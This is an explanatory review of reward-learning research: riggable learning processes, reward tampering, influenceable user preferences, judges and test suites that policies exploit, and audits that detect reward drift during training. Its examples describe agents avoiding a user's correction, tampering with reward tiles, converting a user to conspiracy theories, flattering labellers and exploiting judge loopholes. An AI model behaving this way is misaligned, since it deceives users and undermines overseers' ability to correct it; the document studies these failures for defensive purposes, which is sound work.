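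If the parents' answers are independent, the learning process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, because no single fact can account for both answers. In an environment where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banker, so banker would have to be the right answer. But doctor would also have to be right, because a child who asks the father becomes certain of doctor.

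### How much protection does unriggability give?

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As a partial converse, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies.

The construction changes the reward functions. For the independent parents, the environment where both say banker gets 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function, and the environments where they disagree get half the banker function plus half the doctor function. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers agreement and disagreement equally likely, so the child's expected reward function is the average of the two, which is the banker function, as before.

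This equivalence doesn't rule out bad behavior, because the two processes also share any undesirable optimal policy. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the pieces, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, the goal is "white wins" half the time, which makes the process unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the optimal policy is to swap. By the theorem, the same swap is also optimal under some uninfluenceable process with different reward functions. A developer therefore needs to check that the fact being learned is the intended one, as well as whether the learner can influence it.

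### Policies that are worse under every candidate reward

A riggable process can even lead a learner to choose an action that is penalized under every reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, but asking the mother now subtracts 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks the mother, because doing so earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father earns 1.

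But asking the mother is worse whichever career is right. The banker function gives 9 for asking her and 10 for asking the father, while the doctor function gives 0 and 1. The child prefers the mother only because the value formula compares 9 points under one reward function with 1 point under another. The system can likewise prefer the leading question when it is worse for both tasks. If asking it reduced the reward by 1 point regardless of the user's answer, the system would earn 9 instead of 10 for task A and 3 instead of 4 for task B, but the leading question would still average 8.4, compared with 7 for the neutral question.

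Armstrong and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, in which another policy is certain to do better under every candidate reward. A process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its candidate reward functions makes the optimal policy commit such a sacrifice. An affine relabelling replaces each reward function with another, and each weighted mixture with the same mixture of the replacements. Subtracting 1 whenever the child asks the mother is one example. A riggable process therefore doesn't always lead to a sacrifice with its original rewards. The original parents example doesn't, because asking the mother carries no penalty there.

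### Learning from what the user would have said

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward counterfactually, and they illustrate this with a reward written in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write there in an hour, it can write the reward itself. They would instead tell it to maximise the reward that the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own message is no evidence of what the person would have written.

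The method fixes a default policy, d, and defines the reward function by what the learning process would have produced under it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | d, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The learner's actual policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable. In the two-task example, the default could be to ask the neutral question. A system that asked the leading question and heard "A" would calculate a probability of 0.5/0.9, or 56%, that the user would have chosen A without the prompting. Doing A would earn 5.6 on average in those cases, and doing B after hearing "B" would earn 4. The leading question would now earn 5.4 on average overall, compared with 7 for the neutral question, because the neutral question's answer is more informative.

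The researchers tested the method in a grid with a mother, a father, money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. They trained an ordinary learner and a counterfactual one 1,000 times in each setting, using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They defined the mother's answer as correct and made going straight to her the default policy.

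| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it measures | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

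When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary learner avoids asking. Until it asks, its reward function remains half banker and half doctor, so it gets half credit for the money. A developer who looked only at measured reward would think this learner was doing much better than the counterfactual one.

In practice, the remedy requires a good estimate of how users would have responded under the default policy. In the two-task system, somebody must ask enough users the neutral question to establish that the leading question raises the share choosing A from 50% to 90%. The default policy must also be neutral. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the method can require a lot of computation, and that the learner may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy, such as when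 the user corrects a mistake that only the actual policy makes.

Armstrong and colleagues note that, more generally, a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make it uninfluenceable, developers have to settle much of the definition in advance, which is the work they hoped to avoid by learning the reward.

### Can a learner be built not to tamper?

Everitt and colleagues study reward tampering, which includes interfering with the feedback that trains a reward function. Asking a leading question can count as such interference. Reward tampering also includes interfering with the reward function's inputs, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

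In one example, a user wants an agent to collect diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also stand on special tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. The optimal behaviour depends on how the designer defines the agent's objective.

| Objective | Optimal behaviour |
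|---|---|
| Maximise whatever reward arrives | Make rocks and diamonds both pay, then collect both |
| Judge future outcomes by the current reward function, and plan for later changes to it | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Judge future outcomes by the current reward function, and plan as if it will not change | Leave the tiles alone, accept the correction and collect diamonds |
| Treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's correction as evidence | Go to the user first, then collect diamonds |

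An agent that uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it has a reason to avoid correction, because a corrected future version of it would stop collecting rocks. An agent that doesn't plan for these changes has no reason to avoid the user, but it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

An agent that treats the intended reward as an unknown fact plans for corrections and still treats them as useful. But its designer must specify how the evidence relates to the true reward, and a model that assumes honest feedback will misinterpret feedback the agent has influenced. Labels that an outsider has deliberately corrupted will also mislead the agent unless its model treats their source as unreliable. The agent's incentive to learn may even be too strong. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent forcefully interrogating the user.

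Their proofs use causal diagrams to show that an agent can't gain by tampering under stated assumptions, for example that its reward function affects the world only through its actions. The proofs are useful for choosing an objective, but the paper doesn't test whether training on such an objective produces the optimal behaviour. It also leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

### What if the user's preferences change?

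Uninfluenceable learning assumes that some fact determines the right reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question this assumption for people whose preferences change, partly because of the AI system. In their model, a person's reward function R_θ depends on a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both θ and the outside world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every R_θ the person could come to have.

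Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob objects to this and rates it at −100. If the system does it anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at +100 from then on. They compare eight objectives, five of which show the range of problems.

| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | With three or more steps, the system converts Bob, because his later ratings outweigh the first |
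| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if it acts only once |
| The person at the start | If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system gives up on improving preferences, and unwanted influence remains possible |
| Every version of the person, who must each find the policy at least as good as inaction | The system often can't do anything |

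A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that maximises his initial reward function encourages him to become one and then keeps him at it, even though he then rates his situation −10 at every step.

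Judging a system by what people would have wanted without it resembles the counterfactual remedy, with inaction as the default. This protects Bob, but it suits a tutor or a therapy chatbot poorly, because their purpose is to influence people. Carroll and colleagues describe an example with the same mathematical structure as Bob's in which the influence seems desirable. An AI personal trainer nudges a tired person, who then becomes energised and approves of the nudging. The equations can't determine which change is legitimate, so somebody has to decide.

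The researchers invented these examples and their numbers, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The conclusion about Bob also assumes that his ratings before and after conversion are on a common scale, which is contestable. If they aren't, adding them up was a mistake, but the developer still has to decide which ratings to use.

### When does foresight help, and when does it harm?

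Foresight helped in the analysis of retraining because a policy that anticipated the next refit avoided overrated outputs. Here, foresight leads an agent to avoid its user or convert Bob. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the labels.

Gauthier and colleagues' simplified correction for squared error, −(r − U)‖∇φ r‖², compares an output's score, r, with its true value, U, because the labels in that setting equal the true value. The next step is a new derivation, which their paper does not contain. A training step moves the score towards the actual label, L, so L should replace U. If L = U + m, where m is the amount by which the output inflates its own label, then

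−(r − L)‖∇φ r‖² = −(r − U)‖∇φ r‖² + m‖∇φ r‖²

The first term on the right corrects errors in the reward model. The second pays the policy for inflating the label.

In the earlier example, an output had a score of 3, a true value of 2 and a squared gradient norm of 4. A correction with a weight of 0.1 lowered its effective reward to 2.6. If the output persuades the labeller to give it 4 instead of 2, the label is inflated by m = 2, the correction before weighting becomes +4, and the effective reward rises to 3.4. The correction changes sign when the inflated label exceeds the current score, which here happens when m is greater than 1.

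A full refit leads to the same result. Under the conditions given earlier, the refitted model's average score matches the average label, so a policy that anticipates the refit maximises the average of U + m. It will give up 1 point of true value whenever doing so inflates the label by more than 1 point.

The algebra is the same whether the output persuades the labeller or matches a mistaken preference the labeller already had. It assumes each label depends only on the output being labelled. If outputs also change how a person rates later ones, as they do with Bob, a policy with foresight has a further incentive to influence those later ratings, which this formula leaves out.

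### Which training set-ups reward foresight?

A policy can learn flattery without foresight if the flattery earns a better rating straight away. Foresight matters when influencing the feedback lowers reward at first and raises it later.

Standard RLHF gives a policy no foresight about retraining, but Gauthier and colleagues' foresighted policy optimisation deliberately adds it. By the derivation above, adding foresight is much safer when labels come from an answer key than when ratings come from users the policy can persuade.

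Training on long interactions also rewards foresight, but only within each interaction. A chatbot whose reward depends on a whole conversation can learn to ask a leading question in the first turn because it improves the rating after the last. Carroll and colleagues point out that training can't teach a form of influence that takes more steps than the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Even when the influence is quick, a short horizon may end before it increases the reward, as in Bob's case when the horizon is less than three steps.

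Shortening the horizon is a partial solution. A recommender that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait makes users lose trust and click less. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

Developers can also introduce foresight by selecting among whole learners. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Even if each learner's own algorithm counts only immediate reward, a learner whose early behaviour happens to make users easier to please will score better at the next comparison, so selection can favour that behaviour. The same could happen if a company deployed several versions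 of a chatbot for a month and kept the one with the highest ratings at the end.

The choice of algorithm may also matter. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the policy actually takes next, naturally account for later changes to the reward function. Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at each later step, may ignore them. But Q-learning learned to avoid the parents in the grid experiment because the researchers had included the learner's belief about its reward in the state it planned over.

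## What can be found out about a reward model before anything is trained on it?

Training a policy on a reward model is the surest way to learn whether a policy can exploit it, but training is expensive, and a bad result could come from either the reward model or the training settings. Developers therefore test the reward model first, usually by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are labelled pairs of answers that it didn't see in training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

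### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared the accuracy of reward models with the quality of the policies trained on them. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels at random for each. They then used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the two models agreed on comparisons from RewardBench. They also optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the true reward, and compared how much true reward each gained.

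The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty, where 1 would mean that accuracy ranked the policies perfectly. Accuracy is therefore informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. With PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, and coming second every time would have given 0.5.

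These figures may overstate how useful accuracy is as a predictor. The ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in random label errors, while reward models from different developers also differ in their systematic errors. The true reward was itself a model, so the study can't show how well accuracy predicts people's opinions of the policies.

Accuracy would be enough if errors were independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier selection example, where a share 1/(1 + s) of any gain in score is real. Accuracy then depends only on s, the variance of the error relative to that of the true value:

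accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(1/√s)/π

With s = 0.25, the reward model is 85% accurate and 80% of the gain is real. With s = 1, it is 75% accurate and half of the gain is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues found reward models that did not follow this relationship. When they used one model as the true reward, heavier best-of-n sampling hardly ever reduced the true reward. When they used another, the true reward eventually fell under nearly every proxy, although some of these proxies were about as accurate as those in the first case.

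The choice of test answers also matters. The most predictive tests compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, and the best answers with middling ones for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation under PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67. Calibration, or how well a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, had almost no predictive value.

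### Why equal accuracy can hide different risks

Suppose two reward models each get 90% of test comparisons right. One makes mistakes only on pairs of nearly equal answers, so a policy trained on it loses little quality. The other always prefers answers with a fabricated list of references, so it gets wrong the 10% of test pairs in which such an answer is compared with a better one.

A developer now uses the second reward model to choose the best of 16 answers. If the policy adds a fabricated list to 5% of its answers, at least one of the 16 has a list 56% of the time, and the reward model chooses it. If the policy adds one to only 1 in 10,000 answers, this happens 0.16% of the time. The reward model has the same accuracy in both cases, so a developer also needs to know what the policy writes.

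Wen, Lou and colleagues had the policy's own starting model write the test answers and found that this did not consistently improve prediction. An average over typical answers gives little weight to a rare error, whoever wrote them. An audit for exploitable errors has to look for particular errors and estimate how often training would reward each one.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

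*Which Loopholes Get Found?* does this for model judges that grade maths answers. For each of 14 kinds of response that contain no solution, it calculates a quantity called exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is wrongly rewarded 60% of the time earns 6.1 undeserved rewards per step on average, compared with 2.3 for a pattern that appears in 1% and is wrongly rewarded 90% of the time. Conditional advantage, from the planted-keyword experiments, instead measures whether outputs with a feature tend to be right.

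The researchers measured acceptance by submitting each pattern to the judge as an answer to 471 problems, and frequency by sampling the starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This model almost never produces such responses (19 in about 175,000), so in most runs they first fine-tuned it on examples that included all 14 patterns at different rates, together making up about a quarter of the examples. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, using one of seven judges as the only source of reward.

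The policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the most frequent pattern in only 2. Patterns with higher exposure also took over sooner, typically after a few hundred rewards. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

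The judges' ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit them. One judge scored 97.9%, and the judge it was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one run. The more accurate judge was also more likely to accept the patterns the policy exploited.

The strongest evidence comes from ten further runs for which the researchers recorded predictions before training. In six, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that the prediction based on exposure differed from the one based on acceptance or the one based on frequency. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six. In the other four, they blocked one pattern with a rule and predicted which pattern would replace it or remain first, and they were right in three.

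The prediction failed because exposure doesn't account for how often the judge already accepts the starting policy's outputs. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the starting policy's outputs. The pattern therefore earned barely more than the group average that GRPO subtracts, and the pattern ranked third by exposure took over instead.

The same arithmetic explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses on hard problems and almost two-thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore earned an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

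Starting exposure didn't predict later changes either. In several runs, a second pattern overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can still become more common.

The method works well for known patterns in this setting. But the researchers studied one small policy and planted the patterns in it, and the runs with all 14 patterns shared three starting versions of that policy. The results can't show how often a policy without planted patterns would find a loophole, or whether a larger policy would find one missing from the list.

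### Locating the errors in leaky test suites

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* applies similar reasoning to test suites that actually accept wrong programs. Its tasks come from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project had written about 105 extra tests per problem. Before training, the researcher sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and calculated what share of the programs that passed the ordinary tests failed the extra ones.

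This audit predicted where training would reward false positives. Across 216 tasks, its results had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training, or 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The researcher registered this analysis before collecting the data, and it gave similar results in two other model families.

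The extra tests are imperfect too. In a check of all 2,821 false positives from the main model, only about 48% were wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many of the rest were due to problems with the extra tests, such as rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs.

The audit can also miss a leak when the model rarely passes the ordinary tests. If four sampled programs pass and all four are sound, as many as 60% of all passing programs could still be false positives. Programs written during training later exposed leaks in 74 tasks that had looked clean in the 16 samples.

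The audit located the errors but couldn't show whether they would spread. The false-positive share did not grow, even in an 800-step follow-up with two model families and three random seeds for each. This is good evidence against growth for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, but weaker evidence for Llama-3.2-1B, where the test had about a 63% chance of missing a four-percentage-point rise.

### Why one kind of error spread and the other didn't

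Both audits combine what the starting policy writes with what the grader accepts to predict where training will give undeserved rewards. But the amount of undeserved reward at the start doesn't determine whether an error will spread. In the judge experiments, a pattern could take over after starting at an exposure of about 2, or roughly 4% of the rewarded responses on hard problems. In the leaky test suites, false positives started at about 15% of rewarded programs and stayed near that level.

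The likely reason, as with the planted keywords and the wrong answer keys, is how many tasks reward the same error. The same empty response works for every maths problem, while a wrong program usually passes only one task's weak tests. The leaky-suite results fit this explanation. On the task with the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another, and the untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so comparing them suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it.

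For each error an audit finds, a developer could therefore check whether the same output would earn a reward on other prompts. Submitting it as the answer to several hundred unrelated questions would take little compute. An error confined to one task still inflates the measured reward, which rose 8.37 points more with the leaky tests than with the extra ones. But replacing the leaky tests improved the success rate on new tasks by only 0.20 points, and the study puts the upper limit on that improvement at 0.75 points.

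### Constructing outputs that the reward model overrates

Both audits start from outputs that researchers already have. A developer can also construct outputs to expose mistakes, an idea that goes back to *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019). The method searches for imaginary behaviour that the reward model scores highly and asks a user to judge it. If the user disapproves, the high score was a false positive, and the new label helps correct the mistake before an agent can act on it. The method also constructs behaviour that scores low, behaviour that is unfamiliar, and behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree.

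The search maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where τ is a sequence of situations and actions, J is the quantity of interest, such as predicted reward, and p is the probability of τ under a model of the environment. A larger λ favours realistic behaviour. Like frequency in exposure, this gives less weight to errors that are unlikely to occur. It also helps the user, who may be unable to judge meaningless cases.

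Reddy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, the agent trained in a corner far from a trap, then had to avoid the trap when starting from the opposite corner. Reward models trained only on behaviour from the first corner never learned about the trap, and agents using them failed 75% of the time. With constructed queries, the agent never entered the trap. The agents planned their actions using the learned reward, so this tested the reward models under optimisation, though not with a language model. Programs with access to the true reward stood in for the user and made no labelling mistakes.

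### Values inherited from the base model

Some audits examine what a reward model favours in general, without looking for a particular exploit. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because this search is exhaustive, it finds every highly rated answer that is one token long.

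The researchers compared ten open reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, Google's open model family. They used word lists from psychology for two kinds of value, agency (individual success and freedom) and communion (relationships and love). Across 27 positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing.

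The difference was already present in the base models. To show this, Christian, Thompson and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to solve for the reward. If training with reward r turns model p into model q, then r is proportional to log(q/p), apart from a constant for each prompt. This let them treat Llama as if it had been trained from Gemma, and calculate which words the implied reward favoured.

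The log ratio can be very large for words that neither model would use, so the score is the log ratio multiplied by the word's average probability under the two models. A word with a probability of 5% in Gemma and 20% in Llama scores 0.125 × log 4 = 0.17. A word with a probability of one in ten billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama scores only about 0.000005. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love".

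The researchers then trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. In a separate series using 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of it. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both other families after 100,000 comparisons, and another team's models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still had a large gap after more than 630,000.

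Identical comparisons produced reward models with different values, which shows that labels can leave a reward underdetermined in practice. It doesn't show which model is closer to the labellers' values. The main evidence also comes from the scores of one-token answers, not from policies trained on those scores. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" might have little effect on the score of an answer about tax law, where other features would dominate.

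### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

A reward model's scores show which answers it rates higher, but not which property of an answer caused the rating. Each layer of the model represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations. Each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so reading the list directly reveals little.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites these activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. A common version calculates

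z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the list of activations, z holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from z. W_enc, W_dec and b are learned, and TopK sets all but the k largest strengths to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable concept, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate it.

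Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used features like these to reduce reward models' preference for formatting. They created 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted with Markdown and one in plain text. They found features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set ten of them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy without retraining by 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style tends to favour the worse answer.

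Because the autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, the edit changes the scores even when no feature is removed, by about 0.65 to 1.14 on average depending on the layer. The edit helps on fixed comparisons, but only a reinforcement learning run could show whether a policy trained on the edited scores would use less formatting or find another style that the ten features don't cover.

Features can also help developers check preference data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were much more active in either the preferred or the rejected answers of safety comparisons. GPT-4o rated how relevant each feature was to safety. On a sample of 500 features, its ratings matched human ratings more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

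The researchers kept 32 features and used them to rank the comparisons. Removing the comparisons with the lowest safety scores improved the safety of retrained reward models. Flipping the labels of those with the highest scores greatly reduced safety while barely changing performance on ordinary chat. An attacker could therefore use the same ranking to choose which labels to corrupt. These experiments test the features' usefulness better than descriptions alone would, but the researchers evaluated the retrained reward models on RewardBench and did not evaluate policies trained on them.

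Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. The reward is r = Σ zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. A feature with strength 2 and weight 0.3 adds 0.6 to the reward, and setting its weight to zero removes that 0.6. In a case study, changing the weights of safety features shifted scores on the intended data with little effect elsewhere. This is strong evidence of control over the score, but the feature labels are less certain. GPT-4o wrote them from example texts, and a feature called "ethical considerations" might also respond to answers that merely sound ethical.

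### What no test on fixed outputs can establish

A reward model can pass any fixed test and still contain an error that will show up in training. Suppose it wrongly accepts a kind of output that the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts. A test on 3,000 of the policy's outputs has a 74% chance of containing no examples. The 300-step runs against model judges generated 76,800 responses each, so a run of that size would produce about eight examples.

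Eight rewards would probably be too few for the pattern to spread, since the patterns that took over in those experiments had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times first. But a run a hundred times as large would reward this one about 770 times, even if it never became more common. An error that is safe to ignore in a short run may therefore matter in a longer one, though this extrapolates well beyond the experiments, and correct answers might displace the pattern first.

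A larger test would make rare errors easier to find, but its outputs would still come from existing policies. Training changes which outputs are common, and nobody can sample from the trained policy before it exists. Searching for outputs that the reward model scores highly can find errors that those policies would rarely reveal, but failing to find an error doesn't show that there is none.

A fixed test can't reveal a reward model's mistakes if the test's labels contain the same mistakes. Saved outputs also can't show how a policy's behaviour will change the people who rate it.

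## What reveals drift while training is under way?

Once training starts, a developer can check the current policy's outputs, since the reward model now has to score those. The reward alone can't reveal drift, because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

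The most direct check is to audit a sample of current outputs with trusted labels. The developer gets these labels from a source more reliable than the grader and compares them with the rewards. The source might be an expert with a reference answer, a much longer test suite, or an answer key that plays no part in the reward. Its mistakes should be independent of the grader's. Even then, it can be wrong, as when policies learned to deceive a gold judge that had no part in their reward.

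### What an audit should measure

The simplest figure is the gap between the mean reward and the policy's true accuracy. For a pass/fail grader and a policy with accuracy p,

mean reward − accuracy = (1 − p) × false-positive rate − p × false-negative rate

Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time, and the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The mean reward is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, so the gap between mean reward and accuracy is zero even though one wrong answer in five earns the full reward. An audit should therefore measure both error rates as well as the gap.

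The gap also changes with the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a judge gives right answers an average score of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.15. If the policy is right 70% of the time, the mean reward is 0.64 and the gap is −0.06. On harder questions, where the policy is right 17% of the time, the mean reward is 0.27 and the gap is +0.10, even though the judge is just as good. A developer can avoid mistaking this change for exploitation by repeating the audit on the same questions throughout training.

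The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so subtracting accuracy from them is meaningless. Rank agreement, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, still works. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ranking. The relevant figure is rank agreement within prompts, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. A reward model that merely gives higher scores on easy prompts can have good agreement when all answers are pooled and still rank the answers to each prompt poorly.

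### How many labels does an audit need?

Suppose a developer wants to notice if the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 10% between two audits. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of wrong outputs needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430. Only wrong outputs count towards this number, so the trusted source has to label more outputs as the policy improves: about 2,150 if the policy is right 80% of the time, and 8,600 if it is right 95% of the time.

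Larger changes are much easier to detect. The same formula gives about 32 wrong outputs for a rise from 5% to 30%, so a small audit is enough to notice that an exploit has taken over, but noticing it earlier takes a larger one.

An audit that finds no false positives also gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none among 300 wrong outputs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 therefore suggests that the rate is below about 1%, at least for outputs like those sampled.

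These numbers assume that the outputs are independent, but outputs from one GRPO group answer the same question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one prompt. With a correlation of ρ, m answers carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For eight answers this is 8/4.71, or 1.7. If the 430 wrong outputs came in full groups of eight, they would be worth only about 91 independent ones. Gupta and Joshi note that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, but an audit loses information whatever the cause. Taking one answer per prompt avoids the loss.

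Frequent audits also produce false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per audit, 20 independent audits have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If a fresh sample has to confirm each alarm, that chance falls to about 5%.

### Which outputs to label

Training reinforces the outputs that score highest, which are also more likely to be ones the reward model has overrated. Labelling a random sample of 400 from a policy's 10,000 most recent outputs would cover only about 40 from the top-scoring tenth. If 80% of those 40 are right, the estimate of accuracy for the top tenth has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Labelling 300 outputs from the top tenth and 100 from the rest would reduce that margin to about 4.5 points.

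The oversampled outputs then need less weight in any overall figure. Suppose the audit finds that 80% of the top tenth and 70% of the rest are right. The plain average over all 400 labels is 77.5%, which is too high because three-quarters of the labels come from the top tenth. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the outputs:

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 70% = 71%

Weighting every labelled output by 1 divided by its chance of being chosen gives the same answer. Each label from the top tenth then represents 3.3 outputs, and each other label represents 90.

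This makes the estimate of overall accuracy less precise, with a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 4.4 for a random sample of 400. A developer who wants to know both how good the policy is and what training is reinforcing needs enough labels of each kind.

### A judge audited throughout training

Trusted labels usually cost too much to collect on every output. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, avoided this cost by training on maths problems with known answers, which they withheld from the reward. Their judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, reads a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze it. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps of 256 answers each, and logged the judge's score for each of the 25,600 answers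 and whether the answer was correct.

The table compares this judge with an ordinary judge that uses the same base model and calibration data but takes its probability directly from the model's next-word prediction. The last column comes from a separate 50-step run on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed.

| | Calibrated judge | Ordinary judge | Calibrated judge, hard problems |
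|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 | about +0.11 |
| Rank agreement | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.11 |

Calibration error is the average difference between the judge's stated probability and the share of answers that were right. On the full set of problems, the calibrated judge's gap stayed negative and nearly flat. The policy also improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH-500. Training on the answer key reached 76.9%, and training on random rewards reached 72.8%.

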